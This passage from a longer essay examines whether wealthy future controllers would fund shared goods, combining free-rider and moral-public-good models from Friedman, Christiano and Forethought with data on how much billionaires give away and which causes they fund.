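How much of a cosmic fortune rivals would spend on competing depends on what they want. Suppose two rulers share Ruth's preferences but also want monuments, and each gets satisfaction equal to his share of all monument spending, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. When both spend the same amount x, another dollar raises a ruler's share by 1/(4x). Each stops when that gain falls to one billionth, the satisfaction he gets from giving a dollar away. However rich they become, they each stop at $250 million, and after paying for their own comforts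 they give away the rest of their trillions.

If the rulers instead cared about others the way Tom does, each would spend about 19% of his fortune on monuments and less than 4% on other people, however rich he was. If both halved their monuments, neither would lose rank, so both would benefit from agreeing to do so. If each cared about how many more monuments he had than the other, he would value his thousandth monument as much as his first, and he could spend his whole fortune on monuments, as Victor did on galaxies.

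Security would end whatever part of this rivalry comes from fear, such as a race to build warships. But people also mind coming second when it poses no danger to them. The people at Harvard who chose the smaller income faced no threat from better-paid colleagues. Under complete security, rank might even be one of the few things left for the controllers to compete for. A sole ruler would have no living rival, but he could still compare his monuments with those of past kings.

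## Could people who care only a little still pay for the common good?

Two rulers racing to build monuments would both be better off if they agreed to build fewer. Agreements can also help people who want something good to happen but don't want it enough to pay for it alone.

Suppose each of a town's 10,000 people would give $50 to rid a distant village of malaria. Doing so costs $200,000, or $20 each, so everyone would gladly pay their share if that ended the malaria. But a man who keeps his $20 while the others pay still gets almost the whole result, and if the others don't pay, his $20 achieves almost nothing. Either way he does better to keep it, so nobody pays and the malaria stays.

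Economists call this free-riding. A public good is anything that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, such as street lighting. The village's health is a moral public good, an outcome many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it.

### From Friedman to Christiano

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. He wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he gained equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, provided everyone else did. He thought pressure from neighbours could get everyone to contribute in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

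Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, gave a formal theory of how redistribution can benefit the giver too. They imagined Mutt, who earns $10,000 a year, and Jeff, who earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, a transfer to Jeff can leave both better off, so economists can defend it without judging whose happiness matters more. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. When there are many people like Mutt, each has a reason to leave the giving to the others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggested that this may be why governments exist.

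Their colleague James Buchanan at first argued for even more redistribution than they did, but he had largely abandoned that approach by the mid-1970s (Kuehn 2022, *The Hardest of All the Problems*). Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, pointed out that under the theory, taxing the better-off to help the poor can benefit everyone even if people care about a stranger's well-being only 0.00001 times as much as their own.

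Christiano (2020) illustrated this in *Moral public goods* with a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving a dollar away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he gives nothing. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to him as the dollar he loses. On these numbers, each noble would want the tax to rise to about 45% of his income, at which point the nobles and the peasants would have equal total incomes.

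Christiano was replying to David Friedman's libertarian claim that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do it without a government.

A noble in the kingdom would favour the tax with a tenth of his present concern, but would need a hundred times his present concern to give a dollar unprompted. That thousandfold gap equals the number of nobles, so in a country with 100 million taxpayers it would be 100 millionfold. Few people are that much kinder than their neighbours, which casts doubt on one reader's objection that, because concern varies, the most generous quarter could probably pay for the cause themselves wherever most people favour a tax.

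### A million galaxies

Forethought applies the same reasoning to the distant future. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, running as software, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, cares nothing for other people's copies, and values each additional amount of either as much as the first.

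Suppose a million people each have one galaxy. Each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from a galaxy of his own copies and 0.001 from each galaxy of the shared good. If each decides alone, everyone buys copies and gets 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good, there are a million galaxies of it and each person gets 1,000, even though no one has become any kinder.

Someone who breaks the agreement while the others keep it gets 1,000.999, which is slightly better than keeping it. If everyone breaks it, they are all back at 1.

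The agreement is worth making only if more than 1,000 people join. With 500, each would get only 0.5 from the shared good, which is less than he would get from his copies. A single controller who owned all million galaxies would get 1,000,000 from copies and 1,000 from the shared good. He would buy copies, because nobody else could contribute to the shared good in exchange for his doing so.

Victor, who gets twice as much satisfaction per dollar from galaxies as from helping strangers, needs far fewer partners. If three people like Victor made an enforceable agreement to match one another's giving, each dollar one gave would bring two more from the others, so all three would give. This assumes that Victor cares about strangers getting help, whoever provides it.

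Forethought's second example adds ordinary comforts that soon lose their appeal. It has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and everyone values copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
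| 10 billion equal owners, bound by an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Under the agreement, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, and that is worth twice as much to him as a dollar's worth of copies. He also cuts his spending on comforts from $400 to $100 to give more. With fewer than 5 billion owners, though, the shared good would again get nothing. Forethought guesses that people might plausibly value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and that a few billion times is less plausible. It therefore favours dividing power among many people who can tax themselves for the goods they vote for.

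### When dividing power doesn't help

This argument for having many owners depends on people's selfish wants never leveling off. Ruth's wants for herself do level off, so with $1 trillion she keeps $1 billion and gives away the other 99.9%. If a thousand Ruths each have $1 billion, none has passed the point where she starts giving on her own, so together they give nothing. If they agree to tax themselves equally, each dollar one Ruth pays comes with $999 from the others. Each then keeps $1 million and gives away the rest, which is again 99.9%.

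For people like Ruth, one owner does as much for the common good as a thousand who can tax themselves, and far more than a thousand who can't. Forethought finds that the comparison depends on how people's selfish wants level off. If they level off more slowly than Ruth's, many owners with a tax give more than one owner. If they stop completely at some fixed amount, one owner may give more, because only one person's wants have to be met first.

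Agreements don't change the share that Tom gives. If other people matched his gifts a million times over, each of his dollars would do a million times as much good, but under his formula he would still give 4.8%. Forethought thinks many people today are like this, since those who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely change how much they give. But Tom's satisfaction comes from his own gifts, and Forethought acknowledges that this makes what he is buying hardly a public good.

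### Making the agreement hold

Governments solve the problem by forcing everyone to pay. Nobody can free-ride, but people also pay for things they don't value, and what a minority wants may get no money. Praise and shame can also work, though Forethought doubts that they work in communities of more than a few hundred or a few thousand people.

Forethought's researchers hoped at first that advanced technology would let people make voluntary contracts instead. Under one kind, an assurance contract, nobody pays unless enough people sign. If the contract requires every signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it, but if it requires only 90%, each person hopes to be among the 10% who don't pay.

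In a model of the second kind, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. Signing costs $1, and if 900 people sign, each gets $9 of value. The contract still succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people, it succeeds 99% of the time if they value each dollar spent on the shared good at a tenth of a cent. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, success is almost impossible, even though each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

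People who could edit their own minds would have another way to free-ride. Someone who expects to be offered a contract to help fund a shared good could make himself stop caring about it, so that nobody would ask him to pay. Others would then fund it without him. Since everyone has the same incentive, they might all stop caring and leave it unfunded. Forethought concludes that taxation is the best method available, though it has looked less closely at repeated contracts, in which people can see who paid before.

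Forethought also proposes a method that needs no enforcement and could motivate even a sole ruler to contribute. If the universe is vast enough, it may contain enormous numbers of beings who reason much as he does. He can never contact them, but his own choice is evidence of theirs. If he funds something they all value, he can expect that they are doing the same, which makes each dollar he spends worth far more to him. This holds only if he accepts this way of reasoning about decisions.

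### What people would agree on

If people can make and keep such agreements, what they have in common matters more than how much each of them cares. Forethought gives excessive punishment of wrongdoers as an example of a harmful shared goal. It also mentions leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worthless and therefore worse than the private pleasures people gave up for them. It doesn't expect such goals to dominate, because most people's values don't directly conflict.

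People may also prefer to make funding agreements with others like them. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a good for his nation a hundred times as much as a good for all humanity. He could fund the first with one billion fellow nationalists or the second with 10 billion people. The larger group would contribute ten times as much money, but he cares a hundred times less about what it would buy, so he chooses his nation. He and his compatriots could be extremely generous to one another and leave everyone else with nothing.

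Existing governments have a similar bias, because each can tax only its own citizens. Christiano suggested that if people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each government might send abroad only about 10% of the money it redistributes. These people would all prefer a treaty committing their governments to send 50%. Forethought warns that even if an agreement covered all of humanity, people might spend the money on minds like their own when other kinds of mind could flourish more on the same resources.

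### Votes and gifts

People who give little or nothing may still care about the common good, because they may be free-riding. Suppose Tom cared about the total that everyone gave instead of his own gifts. A million people like him, with $42,000 each, would give $2,000 apiece if they made an agreement, but only about a fifth of a cent apiece if each decided alone.

Andreoni showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) that if donors cared only about the total given, the fraction of people who gave would shrink towards zero as the economy grew. Real people give more than that, and he later observed that this model is unlikely to describe large charities such as the American Red Cross. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he argued that guilt, social pressure and the "warm glow" of giving explain the evidence better. So people today may give mostly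 because they enjoy it or fear looking mean. Their gifts could understate their concern for the result, but could also come from people who hardly think about the result at all.

Votes are another measure, because a tax makes everyone pay. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people online whether they would support government action on various causes, donate their own money, or both. When they had to choose, most wanted a combination. *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, from the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association (AAEA), reports that between 10% and 25% of Americans approve of public action for a cause but would not donate to it. The donations and policies in the survey were hypothetical, so respondents did not have to pay for what they supported.

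In November 2019, 70% of Zurich's voters approved a plan to raise the city's yearly aid to poor countries from about $3 million to about $8 million, as the campaigners report in *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*. The city has roughly 400,000 residents, so the increase costs each of them about $12 a year. A large majority was willing to pay for strangers abroad when everyone else had to pay too, but $12 is a small sum for people in one of the world's richest cities.

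Votes can overstate concern, too. One vote almost never decides the result, so a person can enjoy voting for a kind policy without expecting it to cost him anything, and many voters expect richer people to pay most of the tax. A reader of Christiano's post argued, more harshly, that donors who mainly wanted to end extreme poverty would press governments to act together, as they do on other shared problems. Because people do so little of this, the reader thought their scattered gifts looked more like a way to feel or appear good. Foreign aid budgets, which taxpayers fund jointly, are a larger test of the same question.

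The free-rider problem is a weaker excuse for the very rich, who can finance a whole vaccination campaign on their own. If people with $10 billion give away little, they may be saving their money to give later. Otherwise, they probably still want things for themselves or care very little about strangers.

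## How much of their wealth do the richest people give away?

The investor George Soros has given away 76% of his fortune, according to a Forbes estimate cited by Fortune (2026). Google co-founder Larry Page has given away 0.03% of his. The gap probably comes from differences in what they want or when they plan to give.

Most very rich Americans give more like Page than like Soros. Forbes scores the 400 richest from 1 to 5 by the share of their wealth they have given away. On the 2025 list, according to a Forbes article that Graphic Online reprinted, 74% scored 1 or 2, meaning they had given less than 5%. That was the highest share since the scoring began in 2020. Eleven people had given 20% or more, among them Soros, Warren Buffett and Bill Gates. Together the 400 had given $319 billion, or 4.6%.

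The 25 Americans who have given away the most money had donated $275 billion by the end of 2025, or 14% of their combined wealth, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*. The total rose by $34 billion in a year, but the share was the lowest since 2021 because their fortunes grew faster than their giving. The consultancy Bridgespan (2024) had put the share at 16%.

Few of the biggest givers are among the very richest. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) lists the Forbes figures for the top of the ranking:

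| Person | Wealth | Given so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $780 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.06% |
| Larry Page | $270 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.03% |
| Jeff Bezos | $250 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.85% |
| Sergey Brin | $249 billion | $5.1 billion | 2.01% |
| Larry Ellison | $241 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.41% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $213 billion | $6.1 billion | 2.78% |
| Jensen Huang | $162 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.11% |
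| Warren Buffett | $146 billion | $68.3 billion | 31.87% |
| Steve Ballmer | $141 billion | $6.5 billion | 4.41% |
| Michael Dell | $139 billion | $3.3 billion | 2.32% |
| Rob Walton and family | $138 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.57% |

Buffett gave more than twice as much as the other ten combined. Those ten gave $28.3 billion from fortunes of about $2.6 trillion, or 1.1%.

### What counts as given

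Forbes divides a person's lifetime giving by the sum of that giving and his present wealth (ThinkAdvisor, 2023). Buffett had given $68.3 billion and still had $146 billion, so his share was about 32%. Forbes counts only money that has reached working charities. It excludes promises and money still held in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds a donor's money until he recommends where to send it. The donor gets his tax deduction when he pays in, which may be years before anyone benefits.

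The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington, does count money paid into foundations. It estimates that John and Laura Arnold, a couple who made their money in energy trading, have given away $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and have $2.93 billion left. By that count they have given away 62% of their wealth. Forbes's method gives 44%, according to the newsletter Build with Bracket.

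A fortune that grows after a gift also lowers the score. Someone who gives away half of $10 billion and then sees the other half grow to $20 billion scores only 20%. MacKenzie Scott received Amazon shares worth $36 billion to $38 billion in her 2019 divorce from Jeff Bezos, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-2026 she had given away $26.2 billion, yet Fortune (2026) still put her wealth at nearly $35 billion. Forbes scores her at 46%, although she has given away about 70% of what she started with.

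### The Giving Pledge

In 2010 Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or at death. Nobody enforces it. Only 13% of American billionaires have signed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), so the signers are presumably more eager to give than most of the rich.

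The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) followed up the 57 American individuals, couples and families who, in the pledge's first year, promised to give away at least half their wealth. Laura and John Arnold were the only living signers who had done so. The 32 signers who were still billionaires had $908 billion between them, nearly four times what they had in 2010.

The institute calculated that these billionaires would have to give another $367 billion to reach the halfway mark. That is half the difference between what they have left and what they have already given, so the full difference is about $734 billion. They have therefore given about $175 billion so far, or 16% of what they would otherwise have. This share is far more than the 4.6% for the Forbes 400, even allowing for the institute's looser definition of a gift, but still well short of half.

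The original signers have given $206 billion, about 80% of it to private foundations. The living signers' foundations held $120 billion in 2023 and typically paid out 9.2% of their assets that year.

The record of signers who have died is more informative, because they can't give any more. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his $8 billion fortune before he died. By the institute's count, 8 of the 22 Americans who signed and have since died gave away at least half of their wealth, as they had all publicly promised to do. Thirteen apparently gave less, though some of their estates are not yet settled.

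### Six per cent of the returns

Lifetime totals depend on a person's age and on recent stock market performance, problems that a yearly figure partly avoids. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of their returns. Their wealth totals about $16 trillion worldwide and earns some $800 billion a year after inflation, which they could give away without becoming poorer. Forethought thinks they give about $50 billion.

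Nobody measures billionaires' giving worldwide, so Forethought derived the $50 billion from a wider group. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and Forethought assumed they give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, so it attributed about a quarter of the $190 billion to them. The 6% is therefore a reasonable guess at how much billionaires give, but it can't show whether the share rises between $30 million and $1 billion.

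Altrata, a firm that tracks the wealthy, found that American billionaires had donated or pledged about $185 billion in a decade, or 3.25% of their $5.7 trillion (Fortune, 2025). That is 0.32% of their wealth a year, close to the 0.31% from Forethought's figures ($50 billion out of $16 trillion). Both estimates may be a little low, because some donors give anonymously and Altrata compared ten years of gifts with wealth at the end of the decade, when it was highest.

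Billionaires give a larger share of their income than Americans as a whole, but a slightly smaller share of their wealth. All American giving in 2016 came to just over 2% of the country's income, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Hold the Toasts to Generosity*. Billionaires give 6% of their income, about three times that share. As a share of wealth, all American giving in 2016 was about 0.4%, compared with 0.3% for billionaires. The two measures give different results because most people earn their income by working and own little, while billionaires own a great deal and earn a modest return on it.

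Figures for ordinary incomes again show the opposite pattern, with poorer people giving a larger share. Marginal Christianity's *Why the Rich Don't Give to Charity* (2013) reproduces an article reporting that the bottom fifth of American earners gave 3.2% of their income in 2011 and the top fifth gave 1.3%. Some people with low incomes are retired and have savings, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more generous the poor are.

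Forethought adds that billionaires reinvest most of their returns, so charity might be 20% to 50% of the money they don't reinvest. If they give $50 billion a year, they spend between $50 billion and $200 billion on their own consumption and save the remaining $550 billion to $700 billion. So their desire for ordinary comforts does seem to level off, as the argument from abundance predicts. The money they save could eventually go to charity, to their heirs, or to new things they come to want.

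### Does the share rise with wealth?

People who give away little now may give away a much larger share if they become richer. Suppose a man has $200 billion and gives away 2%, or $4 billion. If his preferences have the same form as Ruth's, he will never keep more than the remaining $196 billion. He will give away $204 billion, or 51%, if his fortune doubles to $400 billion, and 80% if it reaches $1 trillion. If he is like Tom, he will still give 2%. The way to tell the two cases apart is to see whether the share given rises with wealth.

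The richest American households seem to give away about the same share of their wealth as the country as a whole. According to an estimate that Giving Compass reproduces, the top 1% gave about $130 billion in 2016 from at least $30 trillion, or just over 0.4% of their wealth. They owned about a third of the country's wealth and made about a third of its gifts.

The economist Gabriel Zucman found a higher figure for the ten richest Americans, who gave an average of 0.94% of their wealth in 2018, according to Business Insider. But only Gates, Buffett and Michael Bloomberg gave more than 1%, and three of the ten gave 0.0%. The average therefore reflects a few unusual people more than any general effect of wealth.

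Under the square-root version of Ruth's formula, the share given away rises from 2.4% at $1 billion to 17% at $10 billion, 54% at $100 billion and 80% at $780 billion, Musk's wealth in early 2026. Weaker concern would lower all these numbers, but while the share is small it would still double whenever wealth doubled. Actual giving does not rise this way. The eleven richest Americans have given 3.4% of their wealth, even with Buffett included, compared with 4.6% for the Forbes 400 as a whole a few months earlier. Only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were on the Forbes 400, according to Fortune (2026), though the donor list left out Scott.

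Following the same people as they grow richer is a better test than comparing different people, who may care about others to different degrees. The 32 original pledge signers who are still billionaires gained about $670 billion between 2010 and 2025, on top of the roughly $175 billion they gave away. If they had all been like Ruth and had already started giving by 2010, they would have given away the entire gain. They gave away at most a fifth to a quarter of it, depending on whether one adjusts for inflation, and less if some of the gifts came before 2010.

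Totals for the rich as a group have not kept up with their wealth either. The 50 largest American donors gave $22.5 billion in 2001, after adjusting for inflation, about $3 billion more than in 2019, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. BOL News' *Who are the world's 34 newest wealthiest individuals?* (2026) reports that the wealth of the Forbes 400 rose from $6.6 trillion in 2025 to $8 trillion in 2026. To keep the share of their wealth they have given away at 4.6%, the 400 would have had to give another $67 billion that year. The 25 biggest donors gave only about half that much in 2025, so the share has probably fallen again.

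Lists of the rich understate their generosity in one way, because people who give away enough drop off them. Feeney was not a billionaire when he died, and seven of the original pledge signers have fallen below $1 billion largely because of their gifts. This is a fair objection to using the lists to judge how wealth affects generosity. It gives less reassurance about the future, because the people who control it would also be people who had kept what they had.

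Most rich people already give something away, so if they had Ruth's preferences, they would have passed the threshold and would now give away every further dollar. People might still start giving on a large scale at some much higher level of wealth. But a defender of the argument has to say that today's gifts come from some other motive, such as habit or reputation, and that a separate concern for strangers will take over later.

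### Waiting until the end

The rich may give late in life. In 2020 every member of the Forbes 400 with the top giving score was at least 78, except John Arnold, who was 46, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes’ Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*. Only four of the 19 people with the next highest score were under 60. Founders who are still running companies tend to put off serious giving.

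Buffett is the best example, and about as close to Ruth as a real person gets. He died in December 2026 with more than $150 billion, and obituaries said that 99% of his fortune would go to charity (Fowler 2026, *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*). The money goes to four foundations run by his three children, who have until the end of 2034 to spend it. Early in 2026, Forbes's method had put the share he had given away at 32%, which would have been a very poor predictor of his final share. He told a reporter in 2010 that he had never given up a meal, a film or a holiday in order to give.

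But the record of the pledge signers who have died shows that most of the rich are not like Buffett. Bequests in the United States came to $62 billion in 2025, about a tenth of the $617 billion Americans gave, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). The estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had died seven years earlier, supplied $3.1 billion of the bequests.

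Gifts at death are also weak evidence about what people who control the future would do. Dying people can't spend the money on themselves, so they are choosing between charity and their heirs, and American tax law favors charity. Fowler estimates that the government could have taken as much as $60 billion of Buffett's fortune if it had gone to his family, whereas it takes nothing from what goes to foundations. If people give late mainly because they are about to die, longer lives would mean later giving.

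Some fortunes have also grown faster than their owners could give them away. Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the institute's report on the pledge, told CNBC, according to Moneywise, that people who suddenly become billionaires deserve "a decade of slack". Scott's experience partly supports him, since she made about 2,700 gifts in five years and is still roughly as rich as when she began. But she also showed that a willing donor can give away $26 billion in that time, over fifty times what Musk has given in his life.

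### Control of companies

Founders also have a reason to keep their shares besides what the money could buy. A large shareholder can choose the directors and decide what the company makes, and he loses that power if he sells his shares to fund a charity. So a founder with $200 billion in shares may feel much less free to give than someone with $200 billion in the bank.

This would explain low giving among people like Zuckerberg and Musk, who run the companies that made them rich. But some founders have given away their wealth without giving up control. When Yvon Chouinard gave away the clothing company Patagonia in 2022, almost all the shares went to a group that funds environmental work, while the voting shares went to a trust that his family guides. Other founders who wanted to give could often do the same.

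Even if the reply is right, it does little to help the argument from abundance, because it implies that the rich value control more than the good their money could do for strangers. The people who control the long-term future would also have to give up some control to let others decide how to use a galaxy. If the wish for control does not level off, it could use up a whole fortune, just as Victor's galaxies use up his.

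### Companies instead of charity

Some rich people think that giving does little good or even causes harm. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Musk thought Scott's donations made the world worse. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and is no longer listed as a signer of the pledge, has said that charity does more harm than good, according to *Миллиардер, не филантроп, плейбой*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. On this view, a founder helps people most by building companies that sell them useful things.

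Useful companies do a great deal of good, much of it for their customers, but a founder does not put money into his company by keeping his shares. If he sells them to another investor and gives the proceeds away, the company keeps its factories and engineers. His reason for keeping the shares must be that he would run the company better than the buyer, or that he would invest the proceeds in new companies more wisely than a charity would spend them. Either may be true of a few exceptional founders, but it is hard to believe of most of the Forbes 400, many of whom inherited their wealth or no longer run a company.

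The argument also depends on there being useful companies that only a particular rich person can build. Once machines do the work and everyone already has what companies can sell them, the people in control could no longer cite the good their businesses do as a reason not to give.

### What moves them to give

Critics of the pledge give other reasons why people signed it. The investor Marc Andreessen described an old bargain in which a founder made a fortune, gave it away late in life and won back public approval. He thinks the bargain has broken down because people now assume the rich give only to reduce their taxes. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the pledge grew out of billionaires' fear during the financial crisis that people would come after them with pitchforks. Kommersant reports both remarks.

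Both men are hostile to the pledge, and Buffett, for one, had promised most of his fortune to charity in 2006, before the crisis. But if the two men are partly right, and some of the rich give to win approval or calm public anger, complete security would make these donors less generous, because they would have nothing to fear from the public and no need to please it. Today's figures would then overstate how much they would give.

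Tax breaks have a similar effect. The institute estimates that in the United States they can cover up to 74 cents of each dollar a billionaire gives. At that rate, a $1 billion gift costs the donor $260 million, so the size of a gift can overstate how much the donor was willing to give up.

### The new fortunes from AI

People made rich by AI will provide new and closely relevant evidence, because some of them expect to help decide how the future goes. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has given away 0.11% of his wealth. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined the Forbes 400 in 2026 with an estimated $25.5 billion, and six co-founders of Anthropic joined with about $15.5 billion each. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, but Brockman has not. According to Kommersant, four people signed the pledge in 2026, down from 11 the year before.

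Pledges are easier to find than actual donations. Most of these fortunes consist of shares that their owners could not easily sell until recently. Rattner (2026), in *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era*, mentions Anthropic's recent sale of shares to the public, which should make it much easier for its founders to give. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so even founders who intend to give away most of their wealth will score low at first. If Collins is right that new billionaires need about ten years, their giving should fairly reflect their intentions by the mid-2030s.

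## What do the rich fund, and who benefits?

In August 2025, Nike co-founder Phil Knight and his wife Penny promised $2 billion to a cancer institute in Oregon, where they live. The institute already bore their name. Di Mento (2025), in *Phil and Penny Knight's donation to OHSU*, ranked the gift first among those publicly announced that year. The money will probably save many lives. But an impartial donor would first have asked whether $2 billion could help other people more than cancer patients in Oregon.

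### What large gifts pay for

Marts&Lundy, an American firm that advises fundraisers, counted 355 gifts of $10 million or more in 2025, worth about $14 billion in total, excluding gifts to private foundations. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) covers everything Americans gave to American charities, not only gifts from the rich.

| Recipient | All American giving, 2025 | Gifts of $10 million or more, 2025 |
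|---|---|---|
| Religion | 23% | No separate figure |
| Human services, such as food banks | 15% | Part of the 10% for "other causes" |
| Education | 14% | 73% |
| Health | 9% | 12% |
| International affairs | 5% | No separate figure |
| Arts | 4% | 5% |
| Environment and animals | 4% | Part of the 10% for "other causes" |

Most of the remaining American giving went to foundations and to broad public causes, including donor-advised funds.

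Higher education received 71% of the money from large gifts, but that includes money for medicine. The NonProfit Times' *Higher Ed Rules, Healthcare Sags When It Comes To Major Gifts* lists the Knights' $2 billion gift to a cancer institute under higher education because a university runs the institute. Moving that gift to health would cut higher education's share to about 57% and raise health's to about 26%. Either way, universities and medicine together receive more than four-fifths of the money.

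The Chronicle of Philanthropy ranks the biggest American donors each year by how much they gave or pledged. Its latest ranking, Di Mento's *Philanthropy 50* (2026), gives the main cause of each of 51 donors (several tied for last place). Eleven chose universities or student financial aid, ten chose health care or medical research, four chose athletics and four chose buildings. Athletics received $871 million, according to Butler Eagle's *Michael Bloomberg, biggest donor of 2025, tops Philanthropy 50 list* (2026). Only one couple, Jacklyn and Miguel Bezos, had a main cause that was clearly abroad. They pledged up to $500 million to UNICEF to fight malnutrition. Nobody's main cause was religion, animals or future generations.

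For 15 of the donors, though, the list gives the cause only as "various", and those 15 supplied $14.3 billion of the $22.4 billion total. One of them, Bill Gates, gave $3.7 billion to the Gates Foundation, which works mostly on health and poverty in other countries. If all of his gift counts as help for strangers abroad, their share of the total is 19%. Without it, the share plainly for them is 2%. The true figure is uncertain because Michael Bloomberg and others also fund some work abroad.

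The Chronicle of Philanthropy's rules hide some foreign giving too. The Chronicle counts money when a donor gives it to their foundation and ignores what the foundation then does with it. It counts a pledge only in the year the donor makes it. *How the Chronicle Compiled Its List of the Top 50 Donors* (2025) explains that Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation more than $4 billion in June 2024, but none of it counted because it was an instalment on a 2006 pledge. MacKenzie Scott is missing from the list because she won't say how much she puts into her giving funds. She wrote that about three-quarters of her 2024 grants went to groups that help struggling people gain economic security.

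Large gifts went to much the same places a generation ago. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Growing Share of 'Megagifts' Goes to Colleges, Hospitals, and Museums, Study Finds* (2007) reports that nearly 80% of the money from gifts of $10 million or more went to colleges, health and the arts in 2001 to 2003. The figure for 2025 was 88%. The two studies may have sorted gifts differently, but the largest American fortunes grew many times over between them, and there is no sign that the money moved towards strangers.

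### How far the money travels

Indiana University researchers studied 20,941 gifts of $1 million or more from 2000 to 2011. About half the money stayed in the donor's own state, according to Philanthropy Daily's *Major gifts going local*. Colleges and universities received 75% of the money left to them in wills from donors in the same state.

Some of the newer rich focus their giving less on where they live. *Does Charity Still Start at Home?* (2019) describes technology donors who send a huge amount of money outside Silicon Valley, which frustrates charities there, and financiers such as George Soros who prefer national and global causes, though the national causes are still in the donor's own rich country.

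The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 506 private donors that fund development in poorer ones. Its report, *Trends in private philanthropy for sustainable development*, puts their spending at $68.2 billion from 2020 to 2023, about a tenth of what governments gave in aid. $52.8 billion of this went abroad. The OECD could trace a little under half of that sum to countries in a particular income group, and 20% of the traced money went to the poorest group. Because that group has a small population, it still received the most per head, $7 over the four years, compared with just over $3 in middle-income countries.

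These totals include some money that few people would call a gift, such as $5 billion from a Spanish bank's microfinance foundation, mostly loans in Latin America on ordinary commercial terms. But the survey covers only the largest organisations and misses much of the giving by Africans within Africa.

American organisations supplied $32 billion of the total, or $8 billion a year, and about $19 billion of that came from the Gates Foundation. American foundations together now give more than $100 billion a year. So apart from Gates, only about 3% of American foundation money visibly went to the development of poorer countries. Including foundations too small for the survey would raise that figure, though probably not by much.

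### Why donors give to what they know

Mindy Gray's sister died at 44 of a cancer linked to inherited mutations. Gray and her husband Jon now fund research on such cancers. She told the Chronicle that donors shouldn't work "in areas that don't move you". More than 35 of the 51 top donors had long relationships, often of five to ten years or more, with the charities that received most of their money. Candid, which collects data on foundations, likewise finds that the largest gifts mostly go to big institutions with longstanding ties to their donors.

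Gratitude explains some of these ties. James Anderson, a consultant to the car industry, and his wife gave $50 million to Wayne State University, where he had studied. Universities also try to sustain this gratitude by employing people to write to former students for decades, whereas a village without clean water has no list of rich people who grew up there.

Donors also get things in return. William Harbaugh (1998) found that a law school's alumni tended to give the minimum needed to reach a higher category in the school's published list of donors. Meer and Rosen (2009) found, in *Altruism and the Child Cycle of Alumni Donations*, that alumni of a selective university gave more as their children approached application age. Their gifts fell after the admissions decision, and fell most if the university rejected the child. A theatre or hospital wing can display a donor's name to people whose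 opinion matters to him.

American tax law favors domestic causes less than it seems to. Donors can deduct gifts to American charities but generally not gifts made directly to foreign ones. However, many American charities work abroad, so a donor who buys mosquito nets for Malawi through one of them can get the same deduction as one who pays for a stadium.

People also give more after reading about one person than after reading statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, gave people $5 and let them donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Rokia lived thousands of miles from the donors, so distance may matter less than whether donors can picture the person they would help. Rich people mostly meet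 and picture the people around them.

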